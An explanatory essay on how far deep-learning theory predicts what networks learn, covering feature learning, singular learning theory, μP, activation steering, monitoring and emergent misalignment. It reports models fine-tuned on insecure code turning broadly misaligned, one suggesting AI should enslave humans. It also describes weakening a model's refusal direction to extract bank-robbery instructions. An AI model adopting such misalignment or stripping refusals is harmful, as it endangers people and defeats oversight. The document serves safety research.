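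A safety engineer would like to have predictions like this. Someone who stopped training at time 2 would know from the formula that the network had learned almost none of the finer distinction. But the exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, specially arranged starting weights and patterns that a linear network can represent, so it doesn't cover learning the concept "dog" from photographs.

### When training changes the features

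A linear network's patterns are fixed combinations of its inputs, while a practical network has to form new features. Whether it does so can depend on a single number that multiplies its output. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, it fit the data with very small changes to its weights. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights had to grow a great deal, and they gathered around the directions that the three neurons used. The loss fell in both cases, but only the network with the small multiplier found the three features.

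Very wide networks show the same split between the lazy and rich regimes. Early theorists scaled down the final layer's weights by the square root of the width. This puts the network in the lazy regime, where the equations become those of ordinary linear regression and theorists can accurately predict the network's error on new data. The resulting theory often overestimates how much data a network needs, because real networks form useful features that let them learn from less data. Scaling down the weights by the width itself lets features form, but theorists can then solve the equations only in special cases.

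The best-developed theory therefore describes networks that do not learn concepts. It may still be useful for safety. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, and if that also holds for safety training, the mathematics of fixed features could help predict the effects of that training. Theorists would still have to take the features learned in pretraining as given, including any feature for deception.

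### Which properties of the input a network uses

For networks that do form features, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed a surprisingly simple rule, the neural feature ansatz, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) In a trained network, the rule says,

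*W*₁ᵀ*W*₁ ∝ average over the data of ∇*f*(*x*) ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ

Here *W*₁ is the table of weights in the first layer, and the left side shows which input directions that layer amplifies. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output *f* changes when each input number changes slightly, so the right side shows which input directions the output is most sensitive to.

For example, the toy assistant that judged requests by harmlessness and politeness learned through gradient descent to output 0.1 × harmlessness + 0.3 × politeness, so its gradient is always (0.1, 0.3). Multiplying the gradient by itself gives 0.01 for harmlessness and 0.09 for politeness. If the assistant had a hidden layer of one linear neuron, the rule would hold exactly. The first layer would weight politeness three times as heavily as harmlessness, so the squared weights would have the same nine-to-one ratio. In a nonlinear network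 the gradient varies from input to input, so the rule averages this product over inputs.

In experiments on various classification tasks, the two sides of the formula had a correlation above 0.97 in the first layer. Similar rules hold deeper in the network. The researchers also used the right side of the formula to give feature learning to kernel machines, an older kind of model that normally works with fixed features. They trained the machine, measured which input directions its output was sensitive to, amplified those directions, and trained it again. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which uses this procedure to find concepts inside language models, says that the procedure matches the best results on some benchmarks of tabular data and closes the gap with neural networks on certain vision tasks. That is fairly good evidence that the formula captures something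 real about feature learning.

The formula is less useful for prediction. The gradients on its right side come from the trained network, so it relates two properties of a finished network. An engineer cannot use it to work out beforehand which features will form. If the cat-and-dog network relied on colour, both sides of the formula would reflect that, but only after training. Simon and colleagues call the formula heuristic and inexact, and say it has only partial theoretical explanations.

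### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Singular learning theory is more directly about which of several solutions training will favour. It treats learning as Bayesian. Instead of following one set of weights downhill, a Bayesian learner gives every possible set of weights a probability, which is higher for weights that fit the data better. A region of weights can then become probable either because its best weights have a very low loss or because it contains a great many weights that are nearly as good. With *n* training examples, the region's free energy is roughly

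*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

where *L* is the loss of the best weights in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the range of good weights shrinks as the loss is required to be closer to its minimum. If the loss depends on a single weight *w* and rises as *w*² from its minimum at 0, requiring a loss 100 times closer to the minimum shrinks the range of acceptable values to a tenth of its original size, and λ is ½. If the loss rises as *w*⁴, the range shrinks only to about a third, and λ is ¼. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ, so a network with billions of weights can count as simple if most of them barely affect the loss.

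Suppose that a simple rule has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while the rule the designers intended, with all its exceptions, has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 60. Their free energies are equal when *n*/ln *n* = 50/0.01, at about 54,500 examples. With fewer examples, learning favors the simple rule. If the exceptions are so rare that following them lowers the loss by only 0.001, it takes about 671,000 examples before learning favors the intended rule. For this reason, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a network might learn a simplified version of human values instead of the values themselves.

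Nobody trains large networks with Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent on small batches. Hoogland acknowledges the gap and says the plan is to make predictions in the Bayesian setting and then check them on ordinary networks.

Some experiments have matched the theory. In one that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, small transformers trained to solve regression problems first came close to a general solution, which had a lower estimated λ, and later to a memorised one with a higher λ. This is the order we would expect from the formula if more training acts like more data. The simpler solution was also the one that generalised, so a preference for simplicity is not always bad for safety.

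Theorists can calculate λ exactly in very small networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) does so for networks with one hidden layer, in both the lazy and rich regimes. In larger networks, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling nearby weights. Sudden jumps in the estimate during training seem to mark when new internal structure forms, though *Math for AI safety* describes the evidence as preliminary and mostly from small networks.

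*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that researchers had already applied such methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Those studies had no independently known mechanism to check the estimates against, and they had not shown that the estimates contained more information than the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much each weight matters.

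For large models, then, λ is mainly useful as a measurement taken during or after training. To forecast with the formula, an engineer would need to list the rival solutions in advance and know the loss and complexity of each. The example gave those numbers for its two rules, but nobody can list the solutions available to a language model.

### Deriving the features for clock arithmetic

For modular addition, theorists have derived the features that networks learn. Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, then 5 + 4 makes 9, which wraps round to 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined small networks that had learned this task and found that the networks represented numbers as rotations around a circle. The features were waves, known as Fourier features, and each neuron specialised in one frequency.

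The method works because of a property of cosines. For a clock with *p* hours, the network can score each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *k* is the frequency. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. With one frequency, the nearest wrong answers on the seven-hour clock still score 0.62. If the network averages the scores for frequencies 1, 2 and 3, every wrong answer scores −0.17 and the correct one still scores 1.

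*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network would arrive at such features when other solutions also fit the data. The margin is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the score of the right answer and the score of the best wrong one. Training with a slight penalty on large weights tends towards the largest margin possible for a given total size of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, the paper proves that each neuron in any largest-margin solution uses a single frequency, and that the neurons together use every frequency. The networks trained for the paper matched this.

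The derivation showed, without anyone having to look inside the network, that the features follow from the task, the network's design and the weight penalty. It came after Nanda's discovery, so it was not strictly a forecast. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended this work by proving a similar result for adding more than two numbers, and tested it by training a network to add four numbers on a 47-hour clock. For this clock, the proof requires 2,944 neurons to add four numbers, compared with 184 to add two, because each extra number quadruples the requirement.

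*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) goes further and predicts the order in which the features appear. The researchers encoded the hours of a 20-hour clock with three waves, whose strengths were 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory implied that the network would learn the waves from strongest to weakest, and a network of 18 neurons did so. This resembles the stepwise learning in the linear network, but occurs in a nonlinear one. The researchers still considered it an open problem to explain precisely why Fourier features emerge. By February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) had presented an account of how training produces the finished model in two-layer networks.

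These results may apply beyond toy networks. *Assign and Add* (2026), which studied a network trained on more complicated arithmetic, found a neuron whose behaviour almost perfectly matched a formula Andrey Gromov published in 2023. Researchers have also found Fourier features in large language models that do arithmetic. But modular addition is an unusually favourable case for theory. Its data have a perfect symmetry and fit in a small table, and a theorist can write the whole task in one line, which nobody can do for telling cats from dogs.

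### What theorists cannot explain

Simon and colleagues list ten open directions, and most concern steps that the simple cases avoid. The linear network learns only through correlations between inputs and outputs, so those correlations are all a theorist needs to know about the data. Nobody knows the equivalent for natural photographs or text. Some regularities are known, such as Zipf's law, which says that a few words are very common and most are rare, and the tendency of images to have similar structure at different scales. Simon and colleagues think networks may often learn mostly from a small set of summary statistics, but they do not know which statistics these are or whether they change during training.

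The lack of a formal definition of a feature is just as serious. In modular addition, a feature is a wave of a particular frequency, so a theorist can prove that it will appear. Interpretability researchers treat a feature as a direction, and usually assume that it is active on only a few inputs and sits in an identifiable part of the network. Until theorists establish when those assumptions hold, a question like "Will training produce a feature for deceiving the user?" is too vague to answer with a proof.

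Theory also has not settled what determines the exponents in scaling laws, even though the laws are so regular. Researchers have proposed that the exponents come from the number of dimensions in which the data vary, from the way networks pack many features into few neurons, or from a mixture of common and rare skills within a task. Several of these accounts predict a power law, so observing one does not show which account is right. Calculating the exponent for a realistic network before measuring it would be a decisive test. No framework does this reliably, although Simon and colleagues report recent progress.

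The other seven directions are:

- finding solvable models that are both deep and fully nonlinear
- finding out whether networks minimise some precise form of complexity
- showing whether finite networks are approximations of infinite ones
- understanding hyperparameters well enough to eliminate them
- relating the curvature of the loss to features and generalization
- explaining why some optimisers work better than others
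- defining the sense in which separately trained models learn similar representations

The question about complexity is the most relevant to the shortcut problem. Researchers have described networks' bias towards simple functions under several names, but made it precise only in special settings. Margin maximisation is one such case, and singular learning theory may offer another. If a single measure of simplicity applied to practical networks, an engineer could compare the simplicity of an intended rule with that of a feared shortcut and estimate which one training would favour.

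### Emergent misalignment as a test of prediction

The clearest test of how well people can predict what a network will learn was accidental. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarizes the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans.

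Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Later papers have also found it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two newer Qwen models on the same data, and alignment fell in all four. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models and thirteen datasets. The models varied widely in susceptibility, with no clear link to size, though the paper used only one random seed for each combination. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways, so the overall rate may hide a large rise in one kind.

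Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey (researchers fixed the methods before collecting the data). The survey tested people's judgement more than it tested any particular theory, since no theory was precise enough to give a figure. The failure is hardly reassuring for safety, because developers need to know whether a model will stay well behaved elsewhere. The experts missed this even though the training data were fully visible and the procedure was standard.

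Soligo and colleagues then looked for the reason. Their research update, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, describes fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To get a model that gave bad answers only to medical questions, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The model trained with the penalty gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

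They then compared the narrow solution with the broad one. The broad solution reached a lower loss on the medical data with smaller changes to the weights, and random disturbances harmed it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned. This fits the general idea that training favours simple solutions. In the free-energy example, however, the simple rule had a higher loss and was favoured only while data were scarce, whereas here the broad solution was both simpler and lower in loss.

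Readers of the update found the lower loss puzzling, since a model that is bad only on medical questions should do just as well on medical data. One commenter suggested that such a model has to detect whether a question is medical, and that its loss rises sharply when it fails to. If it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases but only 0.01 in the remaining 5%, its average loss is 0.33. A broadly misaligned model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22. Another commenter doubted this explanation, because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Soligo and colleagues say a bigger open question is why pretraining gives models such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment.

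Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, came closer to a prediction. They used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 user prompts were from the average of the harmful training data. A GPT model then scored how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers were. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

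A developer could use this to decide which prompts to test first. But the correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues calculated it on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation. They also report it for the network layer where it was strongest, though many other layers showed the same trend. The automated scores correlated only moderately with human ones (0.60). The method also predicts only where misalignment will be worst if it occurs, not whether a new dataset will cause it.

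Distance does not predict the effect of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added one or two random tokens to the end of a prompt, the amount of harm sometimes changed greatly. A direction fitted to the activations predicted harm better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it required harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer could not use it before training.

Their results also conflict with part of the earlier explanation, Soligo and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets share nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found this only for datasets with a similar format. In one model, the directions produced by fine-tuning on medical advice and on insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, or practically none. Removing the medical-advice version's own direction cut its misaligned answers from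 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code version's direction from it raised them to 15.3%. A developer who relied on a universal "misalignment direction" could therefore have made the model worse.

They also dispute the popular idea that the model adopts an evil persona. A model they instructed to be evil was harmful regardless of how close a prompt was to the insecure code (average correlation −0.08). This shows that fine-tuning and direct instruction have different effects, but the data would also fit a persona that some prompts trigger more easily than others.

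Within about a year and a half of being surprised by the effect, researchers could partly explain it and had some ability to predict the pattern of harm. They learned this mainly from experiments on trained models, not by deriving the effect from the equations of training. Such an explanation can still count as deep-learning theory if it is general and testable, but this one is far from settled, given the disagreement over shared directions.

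### Is theory decades behind?

How much theory explains depends on the practice. The table gives five examples, and most of its dates come from works that Simon and colleagues cite. "Explained" means that a mathematical account predicts the main effect.

| Practice | In use or first reported | Explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training networks with hidden layers by gradient descent | 1986 | 2013 for linear networks; no general account yet |
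| Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight | 2014 | Not yet |
| Forecasting a model's loss from a scaling law | 2017 | Not yet, as far as the exponents go |
| Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size | 2017 | 2017 |
| Carrying hyperparameters over from small networks to large ones | 2022 | 2021, before the practice |

Theory can fairly be said to lag practice by decades on feature learning, but not on hyperparameters. Engineers have trained networks with hidden layers for 40 years, yet the nonlinear networks whose features theorists can derive from the task alone still mostly have one hidden layer and an artificial task. In contrast, theorists explained the batch-size rule in the year it came into wide use, and their work on very wide networks came before the method for transferring hyperparameters. Their explanation of that method is still incomplete,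 because the theory concerns infinite width and does not fully account for how well the method works at practical sizes.

The lags are much shorter when measured from the discovery of a phenomenon. In 2020 researchers noticed that late in training, a classifier's internal representations of each class bunch tightly around a single point, and theorists explained the arrangement in 2021. Also in 2021, researchers found that plain gradient descent tends to raise the curvature of the loss to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then hold it there. By 2022 theorists could explain quantitatively why the curvature stops rising, and by 2025 they could closely predict the path of the weights. They still cannot explain why the curvature rises at all for realistic networks. Theorists explained the features that networks learn for modular addition less than a year after those features were discovered.

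These short lags come from a biased selection. An average over only the phenomena that theorists have explained would make theory look quick, because it would leave out the unexplained ones, whose lags are still growing. A fair measurement would start from a list of practices and phenomena chosen without regard to whether anyone had explained them, and would count each unexplained one as a lag of at least its present age. It would also need an agreed standard for what counts as an explanation. Belkin's remark that theory had lagged "far behind", and Ganguli's that engineering is far ahead, are informed impressions, not measurements of this kind.

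Measuring how far theory lags behind practice would show only the past delay, not how long the remaining work will take. The 40 years since hidden layers came into use do not mean that theorists need another 40, because for much of that period few people worked on the question and the networks that most need explaining did not exist. A recent run of quick successes does not mean that the rest will follow soon either, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. It took 12 years to get from the exact solution for linear networks to a theory that predicts the order in which a small nonlinear network learns features.

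The main evidence for how much longer a theory will take is the judgement of people in the field. Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of learning can solve their ten open directions within the next decade, by about 2036. They are well placed to judge the problems, but they also wrote their paper to persuade others that a theory is coming. They say the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago, because large language models do so much more than the networks theorists were trying to explain then.

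## Whether theory has improved the building and control of AI systems

Partial theories may already be useful for setting hyperparameters, tracing a model's outputs to its training data, and finding and adjusting concepts inside language models. Only the hyperparameter rules let engineers predict something important about a large model before training it. Engineers can use them to predict which settings will train the model well, but not how it will behave. The methods for finding and adjusting concepts do affect behaviour, but simpler methods often work nearly as well.

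### Choosing settings for a large model

The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when image networks grew from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. Using the small network's rate on the largest one gave very bad results or made training fail. Trying several rates on the largest network would avoid this, but each try may take as much compute as the final training run.

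An example adapted from the paper shows what goes wrong. Take a network with one input, *n* hidden neurons, one output and no nonlinearity. Each neuron has an input weight *u* and an output weight *v*, so for an input of 1 the output is the sum of *u* × *v* over all the neurons. By the usual convention, each *u* starts at a random value of about 1 in size and each *v* at about 1/√*n*. Suppose that the output is 1 too low. One step of gradient descent adds η*v* to each *u* and η*u* to each *v*, so the output rises by about

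η × (sum of *u*² + sum of *v*²) ≈ η(*n* + 1)

A rate of 0.01 corrects the error almost exactly with 100 neurons, but with 10,000 neurons it changes the output by 100.

Dividing the learning rate by the width fixes the size of the change, but the input weights of a wide network then hardly learn and features do not form, which is called the lazy regime. This happens because the sum of *v*² is only about 1, so nearly all of the change comes from the output weights.

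Maximal update parameterization, or μP, gives each layer its own rule for initial weight size and learning rate. In this network, the output weights start at about 1/*n* in size and have a learning rate of η/*n*, while the input weights have a learning rate of η*n*. Each layer then contributes about η to the change in output from one step, whatever the width. The table shows this change, with the input weights' share in brackets.

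| Neurons | Same rate (0.01) | Rate divided by width (1/*n*) | μP (η = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.01 (1%) | 1.01 (1%) | 1.00 (50%) |
| 1,000 | 10.01 (0.1%) | 1.00 (0.1%) | 1.00 (50%) |
| 10,000 | 100.01 (0.01%) | 1.00 (0.01%) | 1.00 (50%) |

The rules differ for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that with Adam, the hidden layers' learning rate falls in inverse proportion to width. If 0.008 is the best rate at width 256, the hidden layers of a model with width 4,096 get a rate of 0.0005. Engineers also have to change the starting weights, the output layer and part of the attention calculation.

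The cleanest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a translation model with 40 million weights. The researchers either tried settings on the full model or used the same computing budget to try many more on a copy a quarter as wide and transfer the best ones to the full model with μP. Over 25 repeats of the whole search, the median score on a standard measure of translation quality was 35.33 with μP and 35.00 with direct tuning. Training failed when they transferred settings without μP.

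The best-known test was much larger. The researchers tuned a 40-million-weight model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The tuning took 7% as much computing as the final training run. The larger model performed better overall than the published model of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large. The researchers disclosed two flaws in the comparison. Their rerun of the original settings mistakenly used a different form of attention, and they trained the μP model at higher numerical precision. Either difference may explain part of the gap in loss between the μP model (1.98) and the rerun (2.03).

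Developers still use and extend the method. *Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on a video model, describes carrying settings from a model with 30 million weights to one with 1 billion with little adjustment. In *GQA-μP* (2026), Chickering, Wang and colleagues derived the rules for a newer, memory-saving kind of attention.

Other recent results are less favourable:

- In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), the best learning rate varied by a factor of about two under μP and five under the default settings, for models of 10 million to 500 million weights. But the default settings gave a lower loss at every size.
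- In *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), settings from a 150-million-weight model worked at 380 million and 600 million weights, but the learning rate failed to carry over at 1.43 billion.

The most serious challenge comes from *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which describes μP's transfer method as widely adopted. The researchers found the best learning rates for four models of 550 million to 3 billion weights and fitted a formula to them. According to the formula, doubling a model's size lowers its best rate by about 14%, and doubling its training data lowers it by about 22%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. On English and Chinese knowledge tests, the models trained at the fitted rate did consistently better than those with μP settings. The μP recipe combined rules from several papers,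 so one of the additions may be at fault. Still, μP also did worse at 4 billion weights, where the model had grown only in width.

The example above takes only a few lines, which supports the claim in *Quick Paper Review* that a toy model gives much of μP. But the toy model is itself theory, and it shows that each layer needs its own scaling, which engineers had not found by trial and error. They had long guessed large models' settings from small ones, with mixed results. It is harder to say that the heavier mathematics helped. The first formal proof that settings carry over between widths came only in 2026, and it covers linear networks. Yang and colleagues also called it a puzzle that the best settings stop changing at modest widths while the loss keeps improving.

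μP is therefore a real success for theory, though experiments may now do the same job better. It does very little for safety. In the toy assistant that judged requests by manners, a better learning rate would bring the loss to zero sooner, and the assistant would still comply with polite, harmful requests.

### Finding a concept inside a language model

Belkin's group has come closer to controlling behaviour. Its method uses recursive feature machines, the kernel machines that learn features by the gradient formula described earlier. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to find a direction for a chosen concept in each layer of a language model. *Science* published a later version of the paper in February 2026.

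To find a direction for "conspiracy theorist", for example, the researchers ran 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated prompts through the model and recorded its activations, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. At each layer, they trained a recursive feature machine to tell the two groups apart, then used the direction that most influenced its answer to represent the concept.

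Products of gradients can reveal patterns that a linear fit misses. Suppose a concept is present when an activation *a* is either strongly positive or strongly negative, so a good predictor is *a*². Its slope is −2 at *a* = −1 and 2 at *a* = 1. These slopes average to zero, so linear regression would find nothing, but their squares average 4, which shows that the direction matters.

To steer the model, the researchers add the concept direction to the activations while the model runs:

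new activations = old activations + ε × concept direction

A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The researchers choose ε by trial and error for each concept and model. To monitor a concept, they measure how far the activations at each layer point in its direction and combine the measurements into one prediction.

The *Science* paper covers 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, experts, moods, personas and fondness for particular places. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples. The researchers worked with large open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, and found newer and larger ones easier to steer. They could not test closed models such as Claude because steering requires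 access to a model's activations. For the most capable models, the method is therefore mainly useful to the companies that own them.

It is also one of the clearer returns on a theory grant. The researchers thank the NSF–Simons programme and the Office of Naval Research.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Reading a model's activations can reveal far more than asking the model. On HaluEval, a test of whether an answer contains made-up information, Llama with 8 billion weights was right 60.0% of the time when asked directly. The best detector using a recursive feature machine on the same model's activations was right 93.8% of the time. But logistic regression, a linear method that long predates deep learning, reached 93.5% on the same activations.

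The table gives each approach's best score from Beaglehole and colleagues. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bad items caught with the share of warnings that were correct.

| Test | With a recursive feature machine | Linear or logistic regression only | Asking the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up information (8 billion weights, accuracy) | 93.8% | 93.5% | 60.0% |
| Harmful requests (70 billion, F1) | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.426 |
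| Toxic conversations (70 billion, F1) | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.588 |
| Untruthful answers (70 billion, F1) | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.892 |

Most of the gain comes from reading the model's activations, and the theory-inspired method adds only a little for harmful requests and almost nothing elsewhere. For toxic conversations, a much smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for that test scored 0.772, higher than any detector that read activations.

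Even 94% accuracy may be too low for monitoring rare events. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the detector is right 94% of the time on both safe and dangerous answers, only about one warning in 65 is real. A developer could use such a detector to choose which conversations to review, but not to block answers automatically.

Recursive feature machines did better at steering. The researchers asked two models to restate Python programs and steered the models to write JavaScript instead. GPT-4o rated the results from recursive feature machines highest, followed by those from linear and logistic regression. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the direction of greatest variation, produced no valid translation. The researchers ran 15 of the top-rated programs, and 14 worked. All the methods did about equally well at translating between human languages.

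They also tried to change which Newton the model was talking about. They asked it what Newton was known for while steering it towards the American footballer Cam Newton, and it described his career correctly. When they steered with principal component analysis instead, the model called him a basketball champion, and with linear regression it credited him with inventing the baseball. A handful of prompts about two people cannot show how often these simpler methods fail.

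### How reliable steering is

In the abstract for his May 2025 talk, *Feature Learning and "the linear representation hypothesis" for monitoring and steering LLMS*, Belkin said that the technique could guide a model towards "almost any desired concept". *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), a follow-up co-written by one of his collaborators, found that the method as first used could steer an 8-billion-weight Llama model towards only 49.3% of 512 concepts. It calls existing steering methods "remarkably brittle".

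The weak point was the choice of token at which the researchers took the activations, which may seem trivial. A prompt to a chat model ends with a few formatting tokens that mark where the reply should begin, and they had used one of these. Moving two tokens earlier raised success with fears from about 10% to about 75%, but lowered success with moods from 99% to about 73%. A developer who tried only one token could easily have concluded that a model had no steerable representation of some dangerous concept.

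Davarmanesh and colleagues solved much of this with a practical rule. Half of their training prompts open with an instruction that brings out the concept, and at each layer they used the token that attended most to that instruction. This raised the success rate to 78.2% and also helped four simpler ways of finding a direction. They reached about 95% by making further use of the attention values, including to decide how strongly each prompt expressed the concept. So Belkin's optimism about what a model's activations contain may have been right, but his group's theory of feature learning did not provide a way to choose the token.

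The theory also does not explain why steering works. Beaglehole and colleagues stress that a direction that detects a concept may not produce it. Suppose that a model represented each English sentence as a point (*t*, 0), where *t* encodes the meaning, and its Chinese translation as (*t* + 5, 1). A detector could distinguish the languages by the second number alone. Adding its direction, (0, 1), to an English sentence would give (*t*, 1), a Chinese sentence with the wrong meaning. This problem often does not arise in real models, and the researchers call the reason a fundamental open question.

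Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many steering methods with simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour, using models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Prompting worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Belkin's group published its steering method a month later, so the comparison did not include it.

Steering can still do some things that prompting cannot easily do, and the clearest example is an attack. The researchers weakened a model's direction for refusal and got it to explain how to rob a bank. Anyone with a model's weights can do the same. But fine-tuning can also remove refusals, so steering mainly makes an already possible attack easier.

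A more hopeful use of steering is to make a model honest. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* tests this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with four unrelated sources of dishonesty. One honesty direction, taken from the model while it was still aligned, helped against all four. Steering only the tokens that fell on the dishonest side of a boundary preserved much more of the model's ability than steering every token. This is useful control over a fairly large model, but the researchers found the direction by contrasting examples of behaviour and fitted the boundary by logistic regression, so they did not need a theory of how the direction formed.

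### Tracing behaviour to training data

Developers would like to know which training examples made a model misbehave. Kernel machines make the question easy to answer, because their output is a sum with one term for each training example:

output for input *z* = sum of α*ᵢ* × *K*(*z*, *xᵢ*)

Here *K* measures how similar *z* is to the training example *xᵢ*, and α*ᵢ* is a number set by training. To apply this to a neural network, researchers can treat the network as if it were in the lazy regime. They count two examples as similar if a training step on one would change the output for the other.

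The toy assistant shows both the promise and a limit of this method. It complied with a polite, harmful request, giving an output of 0.8. One polite, harmless training request and one rude, harmful one each contributed 0.4 to that output. The similarity between the new request and the polite, harmless one is 8, with −1 because they differ in harmfulness and +9 because both are polite. An engineer would know from these figures that politeness caused the assistant to comply.

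If the engineer then deleted one of the two training requests and retrained the model, the output would still be 0.8, because either request alone leads gradient descent to the same weights. An example can therefore account for half of an output even though removing it would not change that output. With millions of overlapping examples, finding the ones responsible for a behaviour may not show which ones to delete.

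The method should also be more accurate for fine-tuning than for pretraining. If language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, as Simon and colleagues suggest, the similarities stay nearly fixed and the formula is a fair approximation. In pretraining the features change, so the formula is a poor guide to which texts gave the model its concept of deception, for example. In the experiment on insecure code, attribution would have pointed to the insecure code, but the researchers already knew about that code and needed to predict its effect.

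Cost is less of an obstacle when developers can test training data on small models. According to *αTransfer* (2026), Khaddaj and colleagues found in 2025 that training data influence models of different sizes in consistent ways, so a developer can apply results from a small model to a large one. Another team used a 280-million-weight model to choose the mix of training data for one with 8 billion weights. Developers can therefore already design training data this way, relying more on experiments with small models than on theory.

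Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, wants to go further and choose data that will build a particular structure inside a model. The free-energy formula suggests how this could work. In the earlier example with very rare exceptions, the network switched from a simplified rule to the intended one after about 671,000 examples. If the developer made the exceptions ten times as common, it would switch after about 54,500.

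Advocates of theory most want this kind of control because it would let a developer choose between two rules before training and know roughly how much data the choice required. But nobody can yet do this calculation for a language model, because the rival rules are unknown. Developers can already add more exceptions and see what happens. To improve on this trial and error, the theory would have to predict more accurately which exceptions to add, or how many.

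### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a useful comparison because they grew out of much simpler theory, the small-network studies of superposition. A layer with only two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative numbers recovers the right answer. If two features are active together, each with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both seem half as strong as they are. Representing more features than there are neurons therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

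A sparse autoencoder uses this idea to separate the features again. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations, **a**, as a much longer list of numbers, **z**, most of which are zero. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding **a** from **z**)² + β × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in **z**)

The second term pushes most of the numbers to zero, and β sets how strongly. Each position in the list becomes a candidate feature, and researchers look at the texts that activate it to work out what it represents.

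Anthropic's researchers used the method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. When they strengthened it, Claude's answers focused on the bridge. This showed that the method works on a commercial model, but not that it makes one safer. *Quick Paper Review* claims that at least one leading company uses such tools in production, but it does not name the company or describe the use.

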